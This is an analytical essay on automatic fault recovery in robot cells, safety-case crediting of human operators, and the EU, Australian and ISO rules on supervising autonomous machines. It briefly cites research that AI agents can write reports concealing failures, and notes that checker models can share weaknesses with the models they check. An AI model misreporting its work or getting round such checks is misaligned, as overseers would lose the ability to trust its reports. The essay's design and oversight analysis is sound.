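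It would do nothing about the rise to 20 jams a day, however, because each jam starts a new count. The cell also needs a limit on total jams, such as halting after five in an eight-hour shift. If jams occur independently, the cell would almost never halt at a rate of one jam a day, but would halt in about four shifts out of five at 20 a day.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions of software agents into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones, and the same division works for a robot arm's responses to a jam. Backing off 20 mm is reversible because the arm can return. The arm cannot undo dropping the blank into a scrap bin, but it can compensate by taking another. Pulling at twice the normal force may damage the machine permanently, so that should wait for a person. Whether a remedy is reversible also depends on the diagnosis, since even backing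 off can do damage if the arm has caught a cable. A cell that uses only reversible remedies can still hide an underlying fault, such as a bent rack, for months.

**Reports of successful repairs.** A log with one entry on Monday and 20 on Tuesday would reveal the damage within a day if somebody read it. If every entry raised an alarm, fifty such cells would send 1,000 alarms a day, about seven times the acceptable average for one operator under the British alarm guide EEMUA 191. It makes more sense to report the count once per shift and raise an alarm only when it crosses a threshold. Vyas and colleagues also want a record of every proposal, the information behind it, the validator's verdict and the outcome, which would help an engineer find the bent rack.

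Such records are useful only if the faults marked "repaired" have been repaired. Mitchell and colleagues warn that AI agents can produce reports that conceal failures. Yang and colleagues have a separate program, rather than the one that performed the task, check fresh images of the screen to judge whether it succeeded. But separate programs can share a weakness, as Ghanem (2026) explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* for software security, where one AI model may write code and a related model may test it.

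Suppose a remedy fails in 10 percent of jams and the checker overlooks 10 percent of failures. If the two errors are unrelated, 1 percent of jams end in an undetected failure. Now suppose both programs err only on shiny blanks, which account for a fifth of jams, and each errs on half of those. Each program still errs 10 percent of the time on average, but undetected failures rise to 5 percent of jams. In *Recova*, the same vision-language model detects the failure and confirms the repair, so both steps could well go wrong on the same jams. A scale under the rack that registers whether the blank has left would be a better check than running the same model again.

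A robot cell should not repair its own safety functions. Apart from any legal limits on machines that change themselves, people cannot rely on a safeguard that another program can override. Suppose vibration has loosened the switch on the gate, so the cell sometimes stops as if someone had opened it. A recovery system that reset the signal and carried on would reduce downtime and would nearly always be right, but it could start the arm when a technician had gone in to free a blank. The cell should therefore report the faulty switch and stay stopped until a person has repaired and tested it.

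This rule still allows a cell to switch to a duplicate sensor if engineers designed and tested that response in advance. It can also rule out an ordinary-looking remedy, such as raising the limit on the arm's force to free a stuck blank. That limit may protect only the equipment in a fenced cell, but it protects people when a robot works beside them, and the recovery system must not raise it there.

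When a technician presses stop, a circuit outside the recovery program's control should cut power to the robot's arm and keep it off. The recovery program may record the fault and propose a remedy, but neither it nor the production software that restarts idle cells should be able to reset the stop. For example, this protects a technician who presses stop and reaches for a jammed blank while the program is halfway through three attempts to free it.

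The program should also discard those unfinished attempts. If it continues with the second pull after the reset, it may try to pull a blank the technician has already removed. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) presents a way to feed the result of a person's physical intervention back into a language model's plan, so the robot can continue from the actual situation. In a robot cell, the simplest equivalent is for the robot to look at the scene again before it moves.

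### Fewer people inside the fence

The limits make recovery less convenient, but they don't justify sending a person to every jam. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's technical manual cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, maintenance, testing or adjustment, when people are close to the machine and often inside the safety fence. Recovery also makes long tasks feasible. Tang and colleagues calculate that a 50-step task with a 5 percent chance of failure at each step succeeds only about 8 percent of the time. If the machine could recover from 95 percent of those failures, it would finish the task about 88 percent of the time.

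At 20 jams a day, a cell without automatic recovery would need about 7,300 visits a year, against 365 for the cell in the example. The remaining visits would be riskier on average, because they involve the wedged blanks, which may spring loose, and because technicians would have less practice. If each were ten times as dangerous as an ordinary visit, the total risk would still be halved. The benefit would disappear if each were twenty times as dangerous. But if somebody notices the jam count and straightens the rack, the cell goes back to one jam a day, and technicians have to enter it only about 18 times a year.

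## How far a safety case can rely on human intervention

Technicians would enter the example robot cell about 18 times a year, even with a straight rack and good automatic recovery. The owner may want to count a technician's colleague at the control panel as protection for whoever is inside the fence. That colleague would then be part of the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

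### One claim and five conditions

A safety case starts from a claim, supports it with evidence such as tests, records and calculations, and includes an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Owners can easily leave the argument out. A test report may prove that the stop button cuts the arm's power within half a second, but that doesn't show that somebody will press the button in time. The British workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in its *Safety report assessment technical criteria* that a hazardous site's safety report should show that systems requiring human interaction are reliable and that their design takes account of the user's needs.

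Suppose the owner claims that a person can stop or correct this self-repairing cell before it hurts anyone. During the day, one technician goes inside to free a wedged blank while an operator stays at the panel. If the arm has power while the gate is open, a warning lights up and the operator can press stop. The claim should cover only the day, because a technician who answers an alarm at 3 am may have nobody at the panel.

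A safety case can rely on human intervention only if the operator gets the necessary information, is competent, and has enough time, the authority to act and a working means of acting. Saghafian and colleagues group these requirements into "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing, and "causal power", the ability to intervene. The five separate conditions are more useful here because each needs different evidence.

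| Condition | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Trials in which the warning lights up whenever the arm has power and the gate is open | The warning depends on a gate switch that has failed |
| Time | The arm's speed and distance, compared with response times measured at the panel | The recovery program moves the arm at full speed |
| Authority | A written rule that anyone may stop the cell, and records of managers accepting needless stops | The operator loses a bonus when production stops |
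| Working means | Regular tests that the button cuts the power and that no program can restore it | A relay between the button and the motors has welded shut |
| Competence | Recent exercises, including some with unfamiliar faults | The operator learned the procedure two years ago and has never used it |

Whether the operator has time to intervene can depend on one setting. Suppose the technician is two metres from the arm and the operator needs five seconds to notice the warning and press stop. If the cell limits recovery movements to 0.25 metres a second, the arm takes eight seconds to reach the technician. At a normal speed of two metres a second, it takes one. The speed limit is therefore part of the safety case, and a software update that raises it could invalidate the claim that the operator can intervene in time, even if the operator and the button stay the same.

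Operators' authority to stop a robot is harder to document. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance that British regulators and companies wrote together, describes highly reliable organisations as very likely to stop and investigate when something doesn't seem right, and as accepting far more false alarms than is common in the process industries. If a cell's log contains no needless stops in three years, its operators may have excellent judgement, or they may be afraid to stop the robot. A few needless stops, with a record of how the manager reacted, would be better evidence of their authority.

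The operator succeeds only if all five conditions hold at once. If each holds in 95 cases out of 100 and their failures are unrelated, the operator succeeds in about 77. For the operator to succeed in 90, each condition must hold in about 98.

The claim also combines two different abilities. Stopping the cell takes the same single movement every time, but correcting it means working out what the recovery program has misdiagnosed and choosing a better remedy, which could take minutes. A careful owner would claim only that the operator can stop the cell, and would leave any correction until after it has stopped.

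### From conditions to numbers

Process engineers commonly use *layer-of-protection analysis*, or LOPA, to judge whether a set of safeguards is sufficient. A *protection layer* is a safeguard that can by itself prevent a hazardous event from becoming an accident. The analyst estimates how often a hazardous deviation occurs and multiplies this by the probability that each layer fails when needed:

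accidents per year = deviations per year × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails) × …

The formula may also include *conditional modifiers*, such as the chance that anyone is close enough to get hurt. The analyst then compares the result with a target.

Suppose once a year the recovery program tries to move the arm while a technician is inside. The operator fails to stop it one time in ten. The gate interlock, which cuts the power independently, fails one time in a hundred. The expected accident rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. If the operator actually fails half the time, the rate is 0.005 a year, or one in two hundred years.

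The owner would probably never discover this fivefold error from experience, because the interlock prevents 99 out of 100 accidents whatever the operator does. And with one deviation a year, an operator who fails half the time has a one-in-eight chance of going three years without a miss.

The estimated number of deviations can be wrong too. If the forklift bends the rack, jams rise from one a day to 20. If deviations rise in proportion, the cell has 0.02 accidents a year instead of 0.001, even though the operator and the interlock are as reliable as before. A recovery program that hides the jams would also hide this increase.

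### The customary 0.1

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in December 2020, describes an ordinary safety alarm with an operator's response as reducing risk by a factor of up to ten, which corresponds to a failure probability of at least 0.1. If the owner claims a larger reduction, the alarm and the operator count as a *safety instrumented system*, the category that includes automatic shutdown systems, and must meet the stricter standard for those systems.

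HSE's older guidance on control systems gives the same 0.1 as typical for an operator in a well-designed system. It adds that 0.01 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, if somebody monitors and reviews these arrangements. So 0.1 is a convention about how much an owner may normally claim, and an operator can easily do worse.

The Process Safety Leadership Group defines the operator's layer of protection as the alarm, the operator, the screen, any communications the operator needs, and the valve or pump that stops the process. A safety case can claim credit for this layer only if there is enough time for all of them to work. If a failed gauge caused the trouble, an alarm from the same gauge doesn't count. Where operators have to discover an overflow themselves, occasional checks don't count either. The site has to give them time for checks at set intervals,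 write the procedure down and verify that they follow it.

For alarms that count as safety systems, HSE's older guidance also repeats advice from the British alarm guide EEMUA 191. The operator should have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and the owner should state and verify the workload. "Press stop when the warning lights up" is such a response, but "watch the robot and intervene if it behaves strangely" is not, and a supervisor's job description may well contain little more than the second instruction.

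The failure probability of an alarm layer includes equipment failures as well as operator failures. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013) gives example calculations in which the hardware contributes 0.045 if the alarm runs through the ordinary control system and 0.024 if the equipment is safety-rated. With the ordinary hardware, an operator with a failure probability of 0.1 gives a layer with a failure probability of about 0.14. To bring that layer down to 0.1, the operator's failure probability must be no more than about 0.06. Even with the safety-rated hardware, an exceptional operator at 0.01 gives a layer at about 0.034, because the hardware's contribution always keeps the layer's failure probability above the operator's.

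### Safeguards that fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the panel's warning and the interlock both use the same gate switch, which fails to register an open gate in 0.5 percent of cases. The operator still fails 10 percent of the time overall and the interlock 1 percent, but both fail whenever the switch does. That gives about 0.0055 accidents a year, more than five times the original estimate. Better operator training would hardly reduce this rate, because switch failures alone account for 0.005.

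Something similar happened at the Buncefield oil depot north of London on 11 December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck. The operators' high-level alarms took their readings from that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch that should have stopped the filling automatically also failed.

Companies that stored fuel in Britain then submitted LOPA studies of their own tanks. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these studies, seven of them in detail. Many failed to show that their layers of protection were independent, and the same level sensor or controller often appeared to serve more than one layer. The operator's failure probability of 0.1 usually came straight from the international standard, with no evidence from the site.

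Eleven of the 15 sites relied on two alarms, each with an operator's response. Several studies put the failure probability of each layer (an alarm and the response to it) at 0.19, the result if the equipment and the operator each fail one time in ten. Five of the studies multiplied two such layers to get 0.036. If both layers depend on one operator, who either responds to both alarms or misses both, the correct figure is about 0.109, three times as high. The second alarm protects mainly against a failure of the first alarm's equipment, and much less against the operator being away from the desk.

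An explosion is less likely to reach anyone when few people are on site, but Chambers and colleagues found that some studies counted this benefit more than once, by reducing both the chance of someone being in the area and the chance of a death. Low staffing also makes it less likely that anyone notices the overflow. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its result depended on an uncertain assumption. Chambers and colleagues worked from the documents alone, so some sites may have had better safeguards than their paperwork suggested.

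Colin Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, later gave three cases in which HSE would refuse credit for an operator (*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, 2016). In these cases, the operator acts through another layer's equipment, relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or has other demands on their time. In the robot cell, the first case would apply if the stop button and the interlock used the same relay.

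Taken literally, the last case would disqualify nearly every operator. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a paper by the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, observes that people who have to respond to a process upset almost always have other tasks in progress. Yet HSE's 2020 guidance still allows the factor of ten, so inspectors presumably consider how heavy the other demands are. A haulage controller who supervises 25 trucks and answers a telephone would have trouble meeting even a lenient version of the rule.

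### How analysts estimate human error

*Human reliability analysis* is a family of methods for estimating the probability of human error in a particular task, instead of using the customary figure. The analyst first breaks the task into steps, such as noticing the warning on the panel, understanding it, reaching for the right button and pressing it. The analyst then gives each step an error probability and adjusts it for the conditions. The Process Improvement Institute lists several conditions that make a task more complex, including similar-looking switches, parallel tasks, the number of people involved and the need for judgement.

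One widely used method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), starts with a base rate for the type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each unfavourable condition:

error probability = base rate × [(m − 1) × s + 1]

Here m is the most by which the condition can multiply errors, and s is the share of that effect which the analyst thinks applies. Suppose the base rate is 0.02 and a shortage of time can multiply errors by up to 11. If the analyst sets s at 0.4, the factor is 5 and the error probability is 0.1. The most important input, s, is a matter of opinion, so another analyst might set it at 0.1 and get 0.04, or at 0.8 and get 0.18.

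An older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), is useful for the problem of two alarms. It raises the probability of a second error according to how closely the second step depends on the first. An operator who normally misses one alarm in ten, and has just missed the first, would miss the second with a probability of 0.145 if dependence is low and 0.55 if it is high. The analyst again has to judge which level of dependence applies.

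In the 1990s Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART, THERP and a third method by asking 30 practising analysts to estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks whose real error rates the researchers knew. About 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real rate. Estimates this accurate are useful for finding the weakest step in a procedure but much less useful for defending a figure of 0.1, because a factor of ten either way extends from 0.01 to certain failure. In a later international study, analysts predicted how nuclear crews would perform in a simulator in Norway. Their predictions varied considerably, even between teams that used the same method.

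HSE's 2020 guidance leaves these methods out of its scope because they need experts and are open to user error. Chambers is more favourable and wants companies to combine them with a proper analysis of the task, but he warns that engineers who concentrate on the number may neglect to look for ways to prevent the error.

Equipment has one further advantage over people in such calculations. If a switch develops hidden faults at a rate of λ a year and staff test it every T years, its average failure probability is roughly

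λ × T/2

A switch that fails once in 50 years and is tested yearly has an average failure probability of 0.01. Testing it twice as often halves that. For an operator, the analyst enters an error probability, and the formula includes no test interval. According to Chambers, establishing whether operators stay as reliable as originally estimated is an unsolved problem. Since skills fade and people check reliable machines less, an estimate made in the first month may be too favourable by the third year.

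### Should the supervisor count?

Engineers can draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. One is that the safety case should count the operator as a safeguard, but claim only a modest risk reduction. Leaving the operator out is also an error, since even an operator who fails half the time prevents half of the accidents that the interlock would let through. HSE treats an alarm that earns credit in the safety case as a "highly managed alarm", with additional requirements for documentation, training, maintenance and testing. An owner who takes no credit avoids this work, and the operator may end up with a worse alarm.

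The opposing position is that a supervisor's intervention is not enough, and that the machine should keep itself safe. Marea de Koning and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland have argued this for highly automated off-road machines, which include mining, forestry and construction equipment. Reporting on the group's paper on the subject, Tampere University (2024) said that conventional safety processes often leave out the risks of AI-controlled machines. According to the university's *Marea de Koning* (2025), de Koning adds in a later dissertation that people struggle to monitor complex automated systems for long periods.

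Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans when working with automated machines* (2025) criticises safety standards for ignoring how hard it is to step in when things happen fast. It describes a proposed *safety reasoning module*, a program that would assess risks while the machine runs and choose which protective action to trigger. The options would be conventional safety functions, each of which gives a fixed response, such as stopping a robot when someone breaks a light beam. According to the source, the module would stop a dangerous process within half a second.

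German experts set similar priorities for driverless farm machines. KANBrief (2025), the magazine of the country's commission on safety standards, reports that existing assistance systems do not detect people reliably enough. Technical measures take precedence over organisational ones, so a tractor's safety system must detect the equipment attached to it and prevent the combination from moving off if it is unsafe. On this view, an owner cannot compensate for an unreliable sensor by having someone watch the machine.

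The argument is persuasive where events are fast, but it does not show that the machine can manage alone. De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo (2025), in *Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction*, worked through the design for a tree harvester that feeds logs automatically while a supervisor in the cab inspects the stems. They concluded that current hardware and software might be too limited to achieve the necessary risk reduction in this case. Nobody had built the module yet. De Koning (2025), in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, accepts that supervisors will for now remain "an integral factor in the safety case", because someone has to intervene when the machine fails.

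Both positions therefore keep the supervisor, but they differ over how much of the risk reduction can be credited to that person. De Koning's group suggests deciding this with five levels of *controllability*, based on how well the machine perceives a hazard and how well it can respond, given human reaction times. If the robot cell detects a leg inside the fence, it can stop itself faster than anyone could press a button, so the operator adds little. If it registers an unusual force but can't identify the cause, it can stop and request help from the operator. If it misclassifies a technician's sleeve as packing material, it gives no warning, and only a person can recognise the danger. The operator matters most in this case, but without an alarm there is no basis for the customary 0.1.

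### Keeping the person without the number

This suggests a compromise in which the owner gives the operator no numerical credit but still lets the operator intervene. The calculation covers only listed hazards, and Chambers and colleagues report that none of the 15 fuel-storage studies described how its analysts had made sure their list of initiating events was complete. An operator who smells burning or sees the arm swing oddly may catch a fault that was not on the list.

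Regulators also worry about reliance on automation alone. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, which covers control and instrumentation at hazardous sites, calls for detailed inspection where a single automatic safety system provides the only risk reduction. According to Chambers, British fuel depots relied on operators both to control tank filling and to prevent overflows. After Buncefield, they still relied on operators for both tasks but added an electromechanical system as a final layer of protection.

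If the safety case gives no credit for human intervention, the robot cell's calculated risk with only the interlock is 0.01 accidents a year. To meet a target of 0.001, the owner needs another automatic safeguard that fails no more than one time in ten, such as a floor scanner that detects legs, with its own relay to cut the power.

The operator could still be worth having. Suppose an unforeseen fault defeats both automatic safeguards once in 20 years on average, and the operator catches 40 percent of such faults. The operator then prevents 0.02 accidents a year, which is 20 times the risk that remains in the calculation. Nobody could justify either figure with evidence, so there is good reason to leave both out of the safety case's arithmetic, but a decision about whether to keep the operator should not treat them as zero.

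However, people can also intervene wrongly. The best-known example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but a panel light suggested that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps correctly started automatically. The operators believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the flow from the pumps, and part of the core melted.

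Intervention can also expose more people to harm. The Process Safety Leadership Group points out that if a site's procedures send operators to investigate a possible leak, more of them may be near the vapour cloud when it ignites. An analysis that uses the average number of people in the area would underestimate the deaths. Similarly, an operator who runs into a robot cell to help a colleague may become a second casualty.

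In the invented example, ten needless interventions a year would cancel the operator's benefit if one in 500 injured someone. That rate seems far too high for a button that only stops a small electric arm, but it could be realistic for an operator who can shut off a reactor's cooling. The case for letting operators intervene is therefore much stronger when they can only move the machine towards a safe state. At Three Mile Island, a design that made it harder to reduce emergency cooling would have protected the core from the operators' mistake. It would also have hindered operators who had good reason to reduce cooling, so such a restriction needs its own analysis.

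Keeping someone ready can be expensive. A year has 8,760 hours and an employee works about 1,700 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. At an assumed $100,000 each, that is $500,000 a year. If the post exists only to prevent those 0.02 accidents a year, each accident prevented costs $25 million. A second automatic safeguard that costs $50,000 and lasts ten years would reduce the foreseen risk from 0.01 to 0.001 accidents a year, or about $560,000 per accident prevented. The owner should buy the safeguard first.

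Keeping an operator becomes affordable if they watch several cells or do other work, but this weakens the claim that they are ready to intervene. Under Chambers's rule, an operator with other demands earns no credit, so a strict safety case can't count the operators most factories can afford. The site still needs enough staff to handle a hazardous incident. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* explains a method for judging whether it has them, extended to automated plant. The method uses hazardous incidents as the worst case because they bring high workload and stress just when people need to communicate and act quickly.

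The weakness of this compromise is that if the risk calculation counts the operator's contribution as zero, removing the post leaves the calculated risk unchanged, and a manager looking for savings may conclude that the operator was never necessary. The owner can reduce this danger by keeping the claim about stopping the cell in the safety case, with evidence for all five conditions but no probability. Anyone who wants to remove the operator then has to withdraw the claim and explain what will deal with unforeseen faults.

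## What laws and standards require of human supervision

A manager who wants to remove the operator from a robot cell has to find out whether the law allows it. A rule on supervision may require someone at the panel, a cell that gives the operator the means to notice trouble and stop the arm, or evidence, for example from drills, that operators do stop the arm in time. An inspector can check the first two quickly by looking through the door and pressing the stop button, but the evidence takes much longer to collect.

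### The supervisor in the EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets out what manufacturers must do before they sell a machine in the European Union. It replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. A company that builds a machine for its own use, such as a factory that assembles its own robot cell, also counts as a manufacturer. The old directive was based on the assumption that a driver or an operator was responsible for a machine's movement, and the new regulation, in its consolidated version of 29 May 2026, adds a *supervisor*.

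Section 3.1.1 of Annex III, the list of health and safety requirements, defines the terms. *Autonomous mobile machinery* has a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". The supervisor is the person responsible for supervising it. The *supervisory function* is remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that delivers information or alerts and accepts a limited set of orders. A driverless haul truck is autonomous mobile machinery but a fixed robot cell is not, so these provisions don't require a supervisor for the cell at night.

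Section 3.2.4 requires the manufacturer to provide, "where relevant", a supervisory function through which the supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must receive "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, along with alerts about dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

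Many of the Australian control rooms described earlier would struggle to meet this standard. A controller who sees trucks on a map but cannot see the ramp does not have a complete view, and the trainee at Wilpinjong had two small pictures of the dozer that hit the excavator. The list of orders also leaves out rerouting, which haulage controllers do all day. The regulation does not settle whether a manufacturer may put rerouting into a separate dispatch system.

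The section also allows the supervisor to give orders only while they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. Read literally, this includes the order to stop, so a supervisor whose camera had failed could no longer stop the truck. A sensible manufacturer would apply the condition to starting and moving, and make the truck stop automatically when the supervisor loses sight of it.

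Section 3.2.4 requires the supervision function to be active but does not require the controller to be attentive, so the trucks could keep running while the controller slept. The section also sets no limit on the number of machines per supervisor and requires no test of how quickly supervisors respond.

Other parts of the annex place most of the safety requirements on the machine. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. The machine must also work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Emergency-stop devices must back up other safeguards, not replace them. De Koning's group holds a similar view, that a machine should keep itself safe.

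### Supervising without watching for long

Section 1.1.6 of the European Union regulation, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account principles that include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The principle does not ban such monitoring, but it is hard to reconcile with making one supervisor responsible for several trucks throughout a twelve-hour shift.

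The principle protects operators, which seems to include supervisors, although a manufacturer could dispute this. Annex III defines operators as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move machinery, and a supervisor who orders a truck to a safe position is moving it.

The definition of the supervisory function resolves the tension better, but only for hazards that the machine detects. Under this definition, surveillance is "non permanent" and the machine has to alert the supervisor when it needs help, so the supervisor can do other work between alerts.

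Suppose a fleet gets into 20 situations a year that need a person, and the trucks raise an alert in 18 of them. The other two could happen at any time in the year's 8,760 hours, so people would have to watch for nearly 4,400 hours for each one. Research on vigilance suggests that they would often miss these events. The annex requires alerts even for "unforeseen" situations, but a truck that classifies a wet ramp as ordinary will not raise one.

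Section 1.2.1 suggests that the manufacturer should deal with those two situations. It requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation not lead to hazardous situations. Decades of experiments on complacency have made a supervisor's lapse of attention easy to foresee, so a manufacturer can hardly defend a dangerous truck by arguing that somebody should have been watching it. On this reading, the manufacturer has to add sensors, restrict the operating domain or keep people out of the zone. However, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the annex requires only that the manufacturer come as close to it as possible.

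### Self-evolving machines and restarts

Section 1.2.1 also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct them so that they remain safe. A robot's jam-clearing program may therefore learn a new way to free a blank, but it may not make the robot reach outside its defined space or take up another task.

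"At all times" requires correction to be possible but does not require anyone to be present, so an unattended cell can still count as correctable. It is also debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a recovery planner that uses a language model but does not learn after installation.

Other rules in the section apply to every machine. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command, and it must not start unexpectedly. Section 1.2.3 allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without human intervention after a stoppage if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Section 1.2.6 applies the same test when a power supply or communication network returns after an interruption.

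If EU law had applied at Goonyella, the restart would have been difficult to defend under these rules, because the truck began reversing while the excavator driver was on foot. The regulation sets the required result and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it, whether with a latched stop, a sensor or a radio call. The regulation would also count against production software that restarts a cell after a technician has deliberately stopped it.

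The annex's rules on records come closest to requiring proof. Self-evolving machines must be able to record the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and each record must be kept for a year. For all machines, a log of interventions and new safety-software versions must remain available for five years. But "intervention" probably refers to changes in the software, not to a supervisor stopping a truck. The records are also required only to show the authorities that the machine conforms, so nobody has to analyse them to check whether supervisors respond in time.

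### Article 14, and a separate route for machinery

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with human oversight more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the two articles cover four of the five conditions for human intervention (information, authority, competence and a working means of acting), but they do not explicitly cover the fifth, time.

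Article 14 also requires the design to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Statutes rarely include psychological findings, but this requirement may achieve little, since instructions and training have not reliably prevented the bias. The article requires that people be able to oversee the system. The provider has to document an assessment of the oversight measures, but does not have to show what share of the system's errors overseers catch.

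The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed both dates. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The amendments move the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so Article 14 will not apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the same deadline for products that remain in Section A.

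This leaves two gaps. First, a manufacturer that sells a machine in early 2027 has to meet the existing Annex III but nothing equivalent to Article 14, and this may remain so for another 18 months. The second gap, which may last longer, is that Article 26 is not among the parts of the AI Act that the European Union amendments require the Commission to carry over. This omission makes some sense because the Machinery Regulation binds manufacturers, not the employers who use their machines. But the duty to assign oversight to competent people with authority would then have to come from general workplace safety law.

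The new requirements will also apply to only some of the AI used in machines. AI in a machine is high-risk only if the product needs an independent conformity assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the machine itself. The amendments clarify that AI intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety function. A program that detects people inside the fence clearly fulfils one, but a program that clears jams may not, even though the robot movements it controls could injure a technician.

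Article 14 may still apply in the control room, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If a mine used AI to score how attentively its controllers watched their screens, that system could itself need human oversight from December 2027.

### Codes for Australian mines

Australian work health and safety law requires a business to provide any supervision necessary to protect people from risks arising from its work. Western Australia and New South Wales apply this duty to mines and have published more specific advice on autonomous machines.

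Western Australia's code on autonomous mining came first, in 2015. The Department of Mines and Petroleum uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations. A mine may use another method that is at least as safe, but a court may use the code to decide what was reasonably practicable. The code calls for autonomous operations to be at least as safe as conventional ones could reasonably be, even when communications fail.

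The code calls supervision "a fundamental safety function", but it mostly means the supervision of staff. The supervisors it describes lead teams, confirm that workers are competent, check equipment and report problems. It covers controllers less directly, through advice to consider how people respond to alarms and warnings. It also excludes remote operations centres, where a growing number of controllers work. A mine could follow the code closely without establishing whether a remote controller can supervise 25 trucks.

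The code does call for some evidence. Mines must document their assessments of workers' competence, and they should regularly test their emergency plans with drills, which can show how people respond. Those plans should include procedures for isolating the autonomous area and shutting down the machines. A drill could measure how long a controller takes to stop the fleet, although the code does not set a time limit.

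The legal basis of the Department of Mines and Petroleum code is out of date. The regulator's page for the code, last updated in February 2025, still links it to the Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994, although Western Australia brought its mines under newer work health and safety legislation in March 2022.

New South Wales published its guideline in September 2020 to help mine operators manage the risks of autonomous machines. *NSW worker-protection guideline* (Phillips, Pearce and colleagues, 2020), a law firm's comparison, describes it as following the Western Australian code. The NSW Resources Regulator's *ROVOA* (2025), a later fact sheet on collisions involving autonomous equipment, shows the state's priorities more clearly. Its critical controls include collision avoidance, autonomous systems fit for their purpose, and effective isolation of equipment. It recommends, but does not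 require, that mines include a review of such controls in their plans for major hazards. The inclusion of collision avoidance matters more than another instruction to watch the screens would, because the mine at Wilpinjong had judged automatic collision avoidance not reasonably practicable.

Queensland issued similar guidance for coal mines in January 2022, according to the trade magazine Mine. The guidance covers risk management, training and the design of safety systems.

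### Two international standards

ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining, was developed alongside the Western Australian code. In September 2014, the code's working group took part in a workshop with the responsible ISO committee to keep the two consistent, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum. The 2019 edition covers the truck and the rest of the system, including positioning, communications and supervision equipment. It requires a risk assessment and the capability to monitor the machines, control access to their zone and stop them remotely. The standard defines autonomous mode as leaving the safety-critical functions to the machine, so it would be odd for the standard to rely on a watchful person. A mine has to comply with it only if a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

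ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for robot manufacturers and another for companies that install robots in cells. In automatic mode, guards and sensors protect people, and nobody has to watch. In manual mode, a technician inside the fence holds an *enabling switch* with three positions. The arm can move only while the technician keeps the switch in the middle position, and it stops if the technician lets go or clenches it in fright. Reduced speed in manual mode is at most 250 millimetres a second. The switch is a rare case of a machine continuously checking that a person is present, but it cannot detect whether the technician is looking at the arm. Similarly, the tests in the standard cover the cell's safety equipment but not its operators' vigilance.

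### The United States and China

The United States has no federal workplace standard for industrial robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration applies its general rules on machine guards and locking off power, along with every employer's duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Federal rules for surface metal mines require operators of self-propelled equipment to "maintain control of the equipment while it is in motion". That wording implies an operator in the cab, but for a driverless truck the operator could be a controller who does not steer. In 2023 the Mine Safety and Health Administration issued a rule requiring mines to adopt written safety programs for surface mobile equipment and to evaluate new technology that might improve safety. Neither mine rule requires evidence that a remote supervisor can intervene in time.

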